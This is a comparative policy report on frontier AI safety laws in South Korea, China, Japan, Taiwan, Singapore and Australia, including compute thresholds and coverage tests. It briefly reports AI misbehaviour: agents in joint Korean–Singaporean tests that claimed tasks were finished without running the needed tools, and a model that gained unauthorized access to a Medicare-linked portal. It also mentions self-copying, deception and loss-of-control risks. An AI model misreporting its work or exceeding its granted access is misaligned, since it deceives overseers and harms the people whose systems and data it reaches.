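The ministry does not appear to have named any model as covered. In *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a mid-November survey of frontier AI rules for ZDNet Korea, Kim (2026) listed the three conditions but did not identify a model that meets them. The largest American models have very probably passed the computing threshold by now, so whether they are covered depends on the two vaguer conditions.

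The act can apply to foreign developers. The US International Trade Administration advises American companies without an office in South Korea to check whether they must appoint a domestic representative. The representative deals with the South Korean government on the company's behalf, so an American developer would presumably submit its safety results through its representative.

### A draft notice on how to comply

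Article 32 leaves the methods of compliance to a ministerial notice. The ministry had included a draft of the notice in an earlier package of regulations, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarizes. The notice was still a draft in late August, seven months after the duty began. On the day the act took effect, the ministry released guidelines on risk assessment, monitoring, incident response and the submission of results, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026) explains that they are only a reference to help companies comply.

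The fullest public account of that draft is BSA (2026), from a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. BSA asked the ministry to wait until a working group had finished reviewing the act. It also objected to the rule on modified models. The notice would cover anyone who brings an AI within the three conditions through a "substantial modification", but it does not define that term. It would also count the computation used for fine-tuning toward the total.

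If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a customer uses another 10^25 to adapt it, the customer reaches the threshold. The customer would then have to meet all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training, while the first company would have none. BSA points out that the customer has no access to the training data or earlier test results, and proposes limiting its duties to the risks of its own modification. That would be fairer to the customer, but it would leave nobody responsible for the rest of the model. The problem should be rare, since few customers can afford that much computation and the original model would have to be just below the threshold.

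The notice would also require a company to file three reports on each safety incident: one within 24 hours of learning of it, another on the initial response within seven days of the first, and a final one within 15 days. The final report would have to explain the cause, the scale of the harm, what the company has done about any remaining risk, and how it will prevent a recurrence.

This schedule is demanding, since California reserves its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life. BSA would have the reporting period begin only once a company has confirmed an incident, and would drop the fixed deadline for the final report. The first change would let a company delay reporting by investigating slowly. The second is more reasonable, because finding out why a model misbehaved can easily take longer than two weeks.

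The definition of an incident has the opposite weakness, because it covers only cases in which a malfunction or a similar cause leads to serious harm to public safety, or in which a risk to life, body or fundamental rights "is actually realized" for such a reason. The theft of model weights isn't a malfunction, and it may not hurt anyone for months. A model that escapes its developer's control without injuring anybody may not count either. The ministry could therefore receive no urgent report about a stolen frontier model, even though it could receive one about a wrongful denial of someone's rights.

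BSA also argues that companies may assess a narrower range of risks if they must report every risk that materializes. The association has an interest in fewer reports, but a vague definition could have this effect, and the ministry could reduce it by listing specific serious harms.

### Small fines and a grace period

The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the minister to correct a violation. Neglecting the safety duty is not itself a ground, so a developer that skipped its risk assessment could avoid a fine by complying once the minister ordered a correction.

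The maximum penalty is about 2 percent of what California can seek for a single violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in roughly that amount every 22 minutes.

In December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). While fines are suspended, compliance with the safety article depends on companies' willingness to cooperate and their wish to stay on good terms with the ministry. Good relations may matter more than the fine to Korean companies that want public contracts or research money, but they are unlikely to matter much to a large American developer.

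The harshest critic is Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, who calls the law "largely an empty shell" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*. Min expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from the country's data protection law, which has a stronger regulator. "Empty shell" is a fair description of the fines. But data protection law can't replace Article 32, because it would do little if a model helped someone make a pathogen without using anybody's personal information.

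ITIF, a think tank that favors lighter technology rules, makes the opposing case in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It wants the National Assembly to fix "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes how the ministry adjusted the act through rulemaking as controversy grew, which shows how much control the ministry has over what the law means in practice.

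The legislature has amended the act once, chiefly to promote AI. It passed the changes on December 30, 2025, and the last of them took effect in July 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the accompanying decree covered matters such as public purchasing of AI and access to AI for people who might otherwise lack it, including jobseekers, farmers and workers at small companies outside the capital region.

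A change to the safety duty is more likely to come from the working group that the ministry launched in March 2026, with members from universities, industry and civil society. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether computing power is still the right test, whether the duty should apply to models or to the systems built on them, and who should have to comply. The ministry does not want to slow developers down. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reported that in September, while officials were revising separate guidelines on high-impact AI, Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued for responsible development over a slower pace.

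### The Korean duty beside a published framework

| Element | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | A risk management system, with results sent to the minister | A framework on ten listed topics |
| Publication | None required by Article 32 | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions |
| Following it | The law requires the safety work directly | The law binds a developer to its own framework |
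| Incident reports | 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days in the draft notice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside checks | The ministry can investigate; no required private audit | No required audit |
| Standard of safety | Risks must be mitigated, but the article gives no pass mark | Developers set their own thresholds |
| Maximum fine | About $21,000 | $1 million per violation |

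The main legal difference is in the third row. A weak filter can satisfy California's law if the developer describes it honestly, but a South Korean official could order the developer to correct it on the grounds that it doesn't mitigate the risk. As with a duty of care, vague promises would not protect the developer.

A Korean developer can publicly promise to withhold a dangerous model, release it anyway and still comply with Article 32 if it manages the risk in some other way. California could enforce such a promise until the developer openly removed it from its framework. The Korean law also doesn't require a published framework that journalists or rival companies could compare with what the developer does.

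### China's filings and security assessments

China's main filing rule is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The provider of any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators interpret this category broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

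The company tests its service, then gives the regulator's provincial office an assessment report with supporting material, such as its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can test the service themselves and tell the company to fix problems. When they are satisfied, the regulator adds the service's name, provider and filing number to a public list but does not publish the assessment.

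This filing works much like a license for consumer services, because a company that cannot complete it cannot lawfully launch. No US state framework law gives officials that kind of control before a release. In a February 2024 technical document, China's national cybersecurity standards committee also told providers to ensure that a model refuses at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

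Those tests mostly concern non-catastrophic risks. The document's main list covers politically forbidden content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. It also tells providers to pay attention to models that deceive humans or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no comparable pass mark for these dangers, so a model could do very well in the assessment and still help someone build a weapon.

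The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without making this filing. California's framework duty also covers internal use.

Amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026 added AI to China's Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. It gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but does not itself require developers to assess models or write safety plans. Other amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), far above South Korea's maximum.

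### Voluntary frameworks and unfinished drafts

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025, is a nonbinding, government-backed catalog of risks and suggested responses for the whole AI industry, not a safety framework for a single company. It covers catastrophic risk more fully than the filing rules do, with sections on weapons knowledge and the loss of human control. If regulators turned those sections into required tests, they could enforce them quickly through the existing filing system.

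Some Chinese laboratories have gone further by choice. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made safety commitments through an industry alliance, covering matters such as adversarial testing and transparency. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published the closest equivalent to an American framework. The framework, which the laboratory is not legally required to follow, sets "red lines" that models must not cross and lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, in areas including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

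Chinese scholars have proposed a general AI law, though their draft is not a government bill. The draft, available in CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), would regulate the development, provision and use of AI. Its first article lists innovation and a healthy industry before national security. AGORA's copy, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, collected in October 2024, is marked as not enacted.

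A narrower government draft could apply earlier, at the research stage. It would require companies and universities to hold ethics reviews of AI research that might endanger health, human dignity, public order, the environment or sustainable development, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. These reviews could identify dangerous experiments even if they never lead to a public service. But reviewers approve a particular activity, whereas a safety framework also sets out what the developer will do if its next model is more capable than expected.

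### Who gets to read the evidence

The best argument for filing is that a company can be more candid with a regulator than with the public. If its filter fails on a certain type of question about pathogens, the regulator needs the exact wording, which the public version should omit. A regulator that receives filings from several companies can also compare them, notice that one company has skipped a test the others consider essential, and demand that it run the test without revealing anyone's secrets.

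For this to work, the regulator has to be competent and willing to use what it receives. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government research body that tests models, is a cautionary example. It kept its evaluation results largely private from its launch in November 2024. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 models it had tested over 16 months, but the list gave little more than their names and the types of test, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (Lee, 2026). The secrecy led some people to question what the institute was achieving.

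People in the industry told Lee they thought the institute was cautious because it was reluctant to expose the gap between leading foreign models and those from a Korean development project led by the science ministry. The institute belongs to a research organization under the same ministry, and the ministry also receives the results that companies submit under Article 32. Because the ministry promotes national AI models, it has a reason not to publicize their weaknesses. If it doesn't publish the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it has been too lenient.

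The institute has begun to disclose more. On June 15 it published detailed results of joint tests with its counterpart in Singapore on whether AI agents leak data. Agents that were good at their assigned tasks often handled sensitive information badly, and some reported work as finished without having run the necessary tools. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so a business choosing an agent could not tell which product to avoid. The institute's director now plans to publish as much as possible unless the company involved refuses.

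That exception shows the limit of voluntary disclosure, since a company with poor results has the most reason to refuse. A law could require companies to publish a summary while officials kept the dangerous details confidential, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. South Korea could add such a duty without changing the safety work that Article 32 requires.

People in South Korea can already read the safety frameworks of the largest American developers, because California's law requires those developers to publish them. But they have no guarantee that a Korean developer not covered by that law will publish its framework, even if the ministry has a complete account of the risks of the developer's model.

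## Why Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia chose voluntary or promotional approaches

By the end of 2025, Japan and Taiwan had passed AI laws that mainly promote the technology, Singapore was relying on voluntary guidance, and Australia had dropped a plan for binding rules. None of the four required developers to write or publish a safety framework. Australia and Japan have since moved toward stricter rules. On November 10, 2026, Australia's government announced plans for binding duties and a regulator for frontier developers. On November 27, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to Japan's law. Both plans still need legislation.

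| | What current law or policy asks of frontier developers | What follows if they don't comply | Direction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | Guidance, advice and possibly publicity | Bill with safety duties and penalties in preparation |
| Taiwan | Nothing specific to frontier models | No penalty under the AI act | Agencies have had a common risk framework since July |
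| Singapore | Follow voluntary guidance | Nothing, outside narrow or sector-specific rules | Guidance extended to AI agents in January |
| Australia | Obey general laws | Penalties under those laws | Binding duties and a regulator announced |

### Japan's promotion act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, and it took full effect on September 1. Most of the 28 articles in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) set duties for the government, which must support research, share computing facilities and data sets, train specialists and draw up a basic plan for AI. The prime minister chairs a new AI headquarters that includes the whole cabinet.

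Companies' duties are mainly in Article 7, which covers anyone who offers AI products or uses AI in business. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient through AI and to create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures. A laboratory that trains a frontier model and a hotel with a booking chatbot have the same duties. The act sets no penalty for failing to cooperate, and Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes the responsibilities in Article 7 as non-binding.

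Under Article 16, government officials collect information on AI trends, analyze cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or "other necessary measures". They may also publish relevant information, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. If officials heard that a developer's new model was good at designing pathogens, they could ask for the test results and advise the company to delay the release. The company could refuse to do either, and the worst consequence under the act would be bad publicity.

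Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines with more specific advice, in line with international norms. The main international norm is the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct for advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Under the code, developers should disclose their policies for managing risk, among other things. Japan therefore had something like a safety framework in its guidance, but it was not legally binding.

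### The options Japan had before it

Japanese policymakers knew that binding rules were an option. In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024), volunteers from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, circulated a draft on legal governance of AI, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. They asked whether Japan needed legal rules for frontier models and noted that Europe, the United States and China were moving toward such rules. That May, a paper by the government's AI strategy team, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), included a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

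A government study group then met seven times from July 2024 and took evidence from 15 researchers, companies and others. Its conclusions, in *中間とりまとめ 概要*, were much milder. The group noted that many people in Japan were anxious about AI and that the country was said to be behind others in developing and using it. It recommended a stronger coordinating body, guidelines based on the Hiroshima process, and government investigations followed by advice. Sector laws would deal with AI in essential services. The resulting act aims to make Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI, according to an official outline, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*.

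The public had four weeks to comment on the group's draft. *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) reports 4,557 comments, 93 percent of them from individuals. About a quarter of the 38 organizations that responded were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries.

The study group said the government should keep examining what rules future risks might need, and the act requires a review in light of international trends and social change. Japan's choice is easier to defend as a provisional one. In early 2025 no American state had a frontier AI law in force, and a government that was unsure what to require could reasonably have started by collecting information, although this plan depended on companies supplying it.

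### Japan moves toward penalties

In October 2026, the cabinet office set up a working group to review Japan's AI act. The group noted that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had refused to cooperate, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The group did not identify the businesses or the investigations.

The working group has seven members, and three of them, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, had helped write the 2024 draft on frontier models. At the first meeting on October 28, members said that Article 16 worked in some respects and not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. They said its provision on infringed rights applies only after someone's rights have been violated, so officials may not be able to use it to demand a report before harm occurs. They also said that Japan's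 sector laws regulate AI close to the point of use and do not cover the development and testing of models. These gaps are serious for a policy on catastrophic risk, because most of the useful precautions come before anyone is hurt.

Other members warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law, and said companies would become timid if they couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them, according to the minutes cited in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who opened the meeting, said the debate could no longer be a simple choice between tightening and loosening the rules.

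The group's outline of November 18 listed five things for the law to contain:

- a duty on providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, with a power for the government to demand other reports
- government powers to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models

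The duties would cover risks such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and serious disruption from a model that behaves unexpectedly. They would also apply to foreign providers whose services people in Japan use to a certain extent.

A company would not be punished for neglecting safety itself, only for ignoring the government afterwards. South Korea's fines work similarly, since a developer there can avoid one by obeying a correction order. The outline is inconsistent about when a company becomes liable. One passage penalizes disobeying an order, and another penalizes not following a recommendation, which is an earlier and gentler step. The bill will have to settle this, because a recommendation that carries a penalty is hard to tell apart from an order.

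The outline did not set any amounts. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. If the bill keeps those figures, the maximum fine would be roughly 30 times South Korea's but below the $1 million that California can seek. The figures come from one small outlet and may change before the bill reaches parliament.

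Companies disagreed about how much Japan should require of developers. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports. Google advised against rigid rules and against duties that apply before release. It would limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, so a theft of model weights would not be covered until the thief used them. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was mainly worried that rules would bind companies in Japan but not foreign ones.

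The outline addressed several of these concerns by calling for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets, and no duplicate reporting. It included no duty to write or publish a safety framework, so the amended law would look more like South Korea's than California's.

The government still favours promotion. The working group said it would be inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and that the basic policy of encouraging both did not need to change. Another government council has begun working to remove rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. In June, Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues (2026), who sit on a council for regulatory reform, had already argued that reform should include new or stricter rules where the risk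 warranted them.

Japan's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on November 27. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that it would require providers of advanced AI services to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to finish the text soon, but no submission date is public.

### Taiwan leaves the details to its ministries

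Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on December 23, 2025. It contains seven broad principles, including human autonomy, fairness, privacy, security and accountability, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan AI Basic Act* (2026). The National Science and Technology Council is the main authority.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs explains in *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* that the government must follow these principles when it promotes AI, though they sound like duties on developers. The act does not require a company that trains a frontier model in Taiwan to assess the model's catastrophic risks, report a loss of control, or write down what it would do if the model turned out to be dangerous.

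Taiwan's AI Basic Act gives developers more benefits than obligations. Lee and Li, a Taiwanese law firm, lists research subsidies, tax and other fiscal incentives, and test environments for new products. *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), a news agency report in Focus Taiwan, describes a duty on the government to promote AI while giving priority to social welfare, digital equity, innovation and national competitiveness. Almost any policy could satisfy the law because it has so many priorities.

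The act distinguishes high-risk AI applications from others and requires warnings on them, but leaves the detailed classification for later. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must produce a risk classification consistent with international practice, which the agencies responsible for each sector then apply. Law.asia's *AI Basic Act* points out that the act also leaves open the possibility that some uses may eventually be banned, without identifying them.

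The ministry announced that classification on July 7, 2026. Tseng describes it in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* as a rulebook for government agencies that deals with civilian risks. The ministry's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* describes it as a common language that lets ministries judge risks by the same standards. This should stop the health and transport authorities from giving the same words different meanings. The classification is a poor fit for frontier models, because each agency looks at applications within its own jurisdiction. A general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a toxin is not a medical device or a vehicle, so it could easily fall outside every agency's jurisdiction until someone built it into a regulated product.

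Taiwan had time to choose a different design. According to a history by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the science council published a draft on July 15, 2024, and the ministry took over the work in 2025 and studied the risk classification alongside it. By the time the legislature voted, California had enacted SB 53 and South Korea's act was a month from taking effect. Leaving the risk classification to a ministry has an advantage over copying either law, because a ministry can revise a classification faster than a legislature can amend an act. But the ministry can only classify risks, so it would probably have to go back to the legislature if it concluded that frontier developers needed binding duties.

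### Singapore's guidance and testing tools

Singapore has no general AI law. Its approach began with the Model AI Governance Framework, which the government published in 2019 and revised in 2020. The framework is a guide for organizations that use AI, covering topics such as internal responsibility, human involvement in decisions and communication with customers.

A separate framework for generative AI, published in May 2024, is much closer in subject to frontier laws. It recommends that developers disclose basic information about their models' safety, much as food companies label their products. It also recommends incident reporting and independent testing. A developer that followed all of these recommendations would do a good part of what California requires, but developers can legally ignore them, and customers have no legal right to the information.

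Singapore has put more effort than most countries into tools that make voluntary testing easier. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, helps companies test AI systems against governance principles, and Project Moonshot, from 2024, does the same for large language models. Both are open source. Singapore's AI safety institute also tests models with foreign counterparts, and it has examined data leaks by AI agents with the Korean institute. AI Verify and Moonshot can give a willing company better evidence, but they were not built to inspect a foreign laboratory's unreleased models.

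Singapore has binding rules where its government sees a specific harm. In 2024, for example, parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, issued principles on fairness and transparency in AI in 2018 and proposed more detailed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. These guidelines are for financial firms and may not apply to the developers of the models those firms use.

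In 2023, Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which leads much of Singapore's work on AI governance, told CNBC that the country was not looking at regulating AI and first wanted to learn how people used it. That is a sensible position for a small country that hosts many technology companies and trains no frontier models of its own. It is weaker on catastrophic risk, because the uses regulators can observe are mostly ordinary. In January 2026 the government added a voluntary framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision.

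### Australia's two changes of course

Australia came closer than the other three to a binding law before deciding against one. In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* proposed ten guardrails that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to publish an accountability process, manage risks, test their systems, keep records and show that they complied. The paper treated the most advanced general-purpose models as a separate category because nobody could foresee all their uses. The guardrails would have given Australia something close to a legal duty to have a safety framework a year before California.

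Ed Husic, the minister in charge, said people wanted to know that protections were in place "if things go off the rails" and that businesses had asked for clarity, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The government was choosing between adapting existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to coordinate them, and passing a single AI act.

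Australia did not legislate the mandatory guardrails that Ed Husic had proposed as industry minister. Husic lost the ministry after the May 2025 election, and in August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the government relied on existing regulators and a new AI Safety Institute, which would monitor and test AI and advise ministers and regulators. The government gave the institute no power of its own to make developers hand over models.

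Husic kept arguing from the backbench for a single AI act. The government answered that the institute would find the gaps. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said it would identify future risks so that the government could respond with suitable protections, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The institute could do this only if it learned of the risks in time, and developers had no duty to report incidents to it.

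The policy lasted about seven months. In a speech at the University of Sydney on July 15, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked frontier developers to invest in Australia but warned that access to its market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate mandatory Australian AI Standards. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* calls this a reversal and expects legislation in early 2027. The standards were to cover far more than catastrophic risk, including data centers and copyright. A separate ministerial statement promised a digital duty of care requiring AI companies to build safety into their products.

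A narrower plan for frontier developers followed on November 10. In June, an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal connected with Medicare, the public health insurance system, and in September the government ordered a rapid review. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, among them to consider compulsory reports of misaligned behavior and criminal penalties for the worst violations. Albanese said legislation would require frontier companies to

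- let independent evaluators examine their models,
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and "ongoing safety and security framework disclosures". The disclosures could make Australia's plan the first in the Asia-Pacific region to codify safety frameworks. That depends on who receives them, since a document that only the regulator reads would resemble a Korean filing, and on whether a developer breaks the law by departing from what it disclosed.

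The government has not set a date for introducing this bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The Medicare incident explains the November plan well, but it explains the overall change of policy less fully, because Albanese had promised mandatory standards two months before ordering the review.

### How well the usual reasons hold up

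The simplest explanation is that these countries had few or no frontier developers to regulate. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its government-backed language model, TAIDE, is adapted from Meta's Llama. The Japanese companies that spoke to the working group do not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier either. This explains why a framework law seemed less urgent than it did in California, where many of the developers are based, but not why such a law would be burdensome. A high threshold would exempt domestic companies, and SB Intuitions asked Japan to make sure that foreign providers were covered.

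Competition for investment is a better documented motive, since Japan advertised its friendliness to AI and Taiwan wrote incentives into its act. But Australia's government now says that its safety duties will build trust and attract investment. Governments have therefore used the same goal to justify both voluntary and binding rules, which suggests that they choose the argument to suit the policy. A duty to publish a framework would also probably not deter a company that already publishes one for California, though a rule that delayed every release might.

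Relying on existing law was a reasonable starting point for most AI, but in Japan, as in Britain, it doesn't cover the stage before a product exists. The Medicare incident also suggests that laws against hacking, which usually require a person who meant to break in, give little guidance when a model does so on its own. Such laws apply after the damage, whereas a developer's duty to assess and contain its models applies earlier.

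Of the reasons for choosing a voluntary approach, trust in administrative guidance has been weakened most by experience, at least in Japan. Guidance works when a company expects to need the same officials' goodwill again, for a license or a government contract. A foreign developer that sells access to its model over the internet may need little from them. The working group did not name the companies that refused to cooperate, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they were foreign. The refusals persuaded the group that the government needed legal powers to get information, and they are the best evidence from the four jurisdictions that a voluntary arrangement had stopped working.

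The influence of the United States is harder to judge. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Australia dropped its guardrails that December. The timing is consistent with American pressure, but the Productivity Commission had recommended a pause earlier in August for domestic reasons. Governments also rarely admit to yielding to foreign pressure, so their silence is weak evidence that they didn't. Stronger evidence comes from 2026, when Australia and Japan both proposed binding duties that would fall mainly on American companies while Trump was still in office. Fear of American retaliation evidently did not stop them from announcing such rules, though it could still affect the final bills.

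## Which developers the proposals would cover

Nearly all the proposals target the few companies that train the most capable models, identifying them by computing power, revenue, spending or some mix of the three. The largest American developers would be covered under almost any of these tests, so the choice of test matters more for a laboratory with rich investors and few customers, or for a big company with a modest AI program.

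| Text | Training compute | Money test | Period for the money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (baseline) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| Utah HB 286 | At least 10^26 | Revenue of at least $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| Michigan HB 4668 | No fixed number | Computing worth at least $5 million for one model and $100 million in total | Previous 12 months for the $100 million |
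| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Total for the previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Total for the previous 36 months |
| Anthropic's plan | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | One year |
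| South Korea's decree | At least 10^26 | None, but two further conditions on technology and risk | None |

In California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, a company that passes the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has a few lighter duties. It must have a safety framework only if it also meets the money test. The figures for Anthropic come from its June framework, as reported by Quartz (2026). Anthropic based its October draft bill on that framework, so the draft presumably uses the same test.

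### Counting training compute

The 10^26 figure is the total number of calculations in a model's training. It isn't a speed, although CSIS explains the unit as operations per second. CSIS traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A common rule of thumb gives a reasonable estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, including the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words that the model processes. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate should count only these active parameters.

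Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). The training takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^25, operations. That is 4 percent below the American threshold and almost ten times Anthropic's threshold.

Now suppose the developer spends another 10^25 operations training the finished model to write software. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the threshold if the law counts later training. The Illinois, Utah and FRONTIER Act definitions all count the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications, as well as the original training run. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping the first run just below 10^26 and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

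Developers often use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The definitions in the three texts don't specify whether the large model's computing counts toward the smaller one's total. The natural reading is that it doesn't, because writing the material is neither part of the smaller model's training run nor a modification of that model.

Outsiders can use the formula only if they know the numbers of parameters and tokens, which leading developers seldom publish. A developer can calculate the total from its own records, but a regulator would need those records to check a claim of 9.6 × 10^25.

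### Two invented developers

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the past three years, Alder, a research laboratory, had $300 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI. Birch, a retailer, had $20 billion in revenue and spent $500 million on AI. Each company's revenue and AI spending were the same every year, and neither company has affiliates.

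In Illinois, Alder has only the lighter duties because its revenue is far below $500 million a year, while Birch, with nearly $7 billion, needs a framework. California's law gives the same result. Alder would have had almost no duties under Utah's bill, which put nearly all of them on large developers.

The FRONTIER Act reverses the result. Alder has passed the thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, so it is a large developer and needs a framework. Birch has spent only half the required $1 billion, so it is an ordinary frontier developer. Neither is a very large developer, because Alder is below both of the higher thresholds for that category and Birch is below the one for spending.

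The FRONTIER Act counts revenue and AI spending over 36 months. If Birch spent $500 million on AI every year, its three-year total would be $1.5 billion, and it would be a large developer under this act too. The thresholds for a large developer average about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending, so the act is easier to trigger than it may look next to the states' yearly figures.

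Anthropic's plan would probably cover neither company. Alder spends about $667 million a year, less than the required $1 billion, and most of Birch's sales do not come from AI. Michigan's bill would very likely cover Alder. It might also cover Birch, but only if computing for model training made up at least 60 percent of Birch's AI spending. Both companies meet South Korea's computing condition, so whether they are covered there depends on how officials interpret the other two conditions.

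Comparing the two as companies, the FRONTIER Act makes the more sensible choice in covering Alder, which spends four times as much on AI and is more likely to produce the next dangerous capability. But both have already trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a pathogen recipe from Birch's model would be just as harmful even though Birch is mainly a grocery company.

### How many models and companies pass

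Estimates of how many models and companies meet these criteria are rough. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's account of the 2026 act, says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations. It cites analysts' projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

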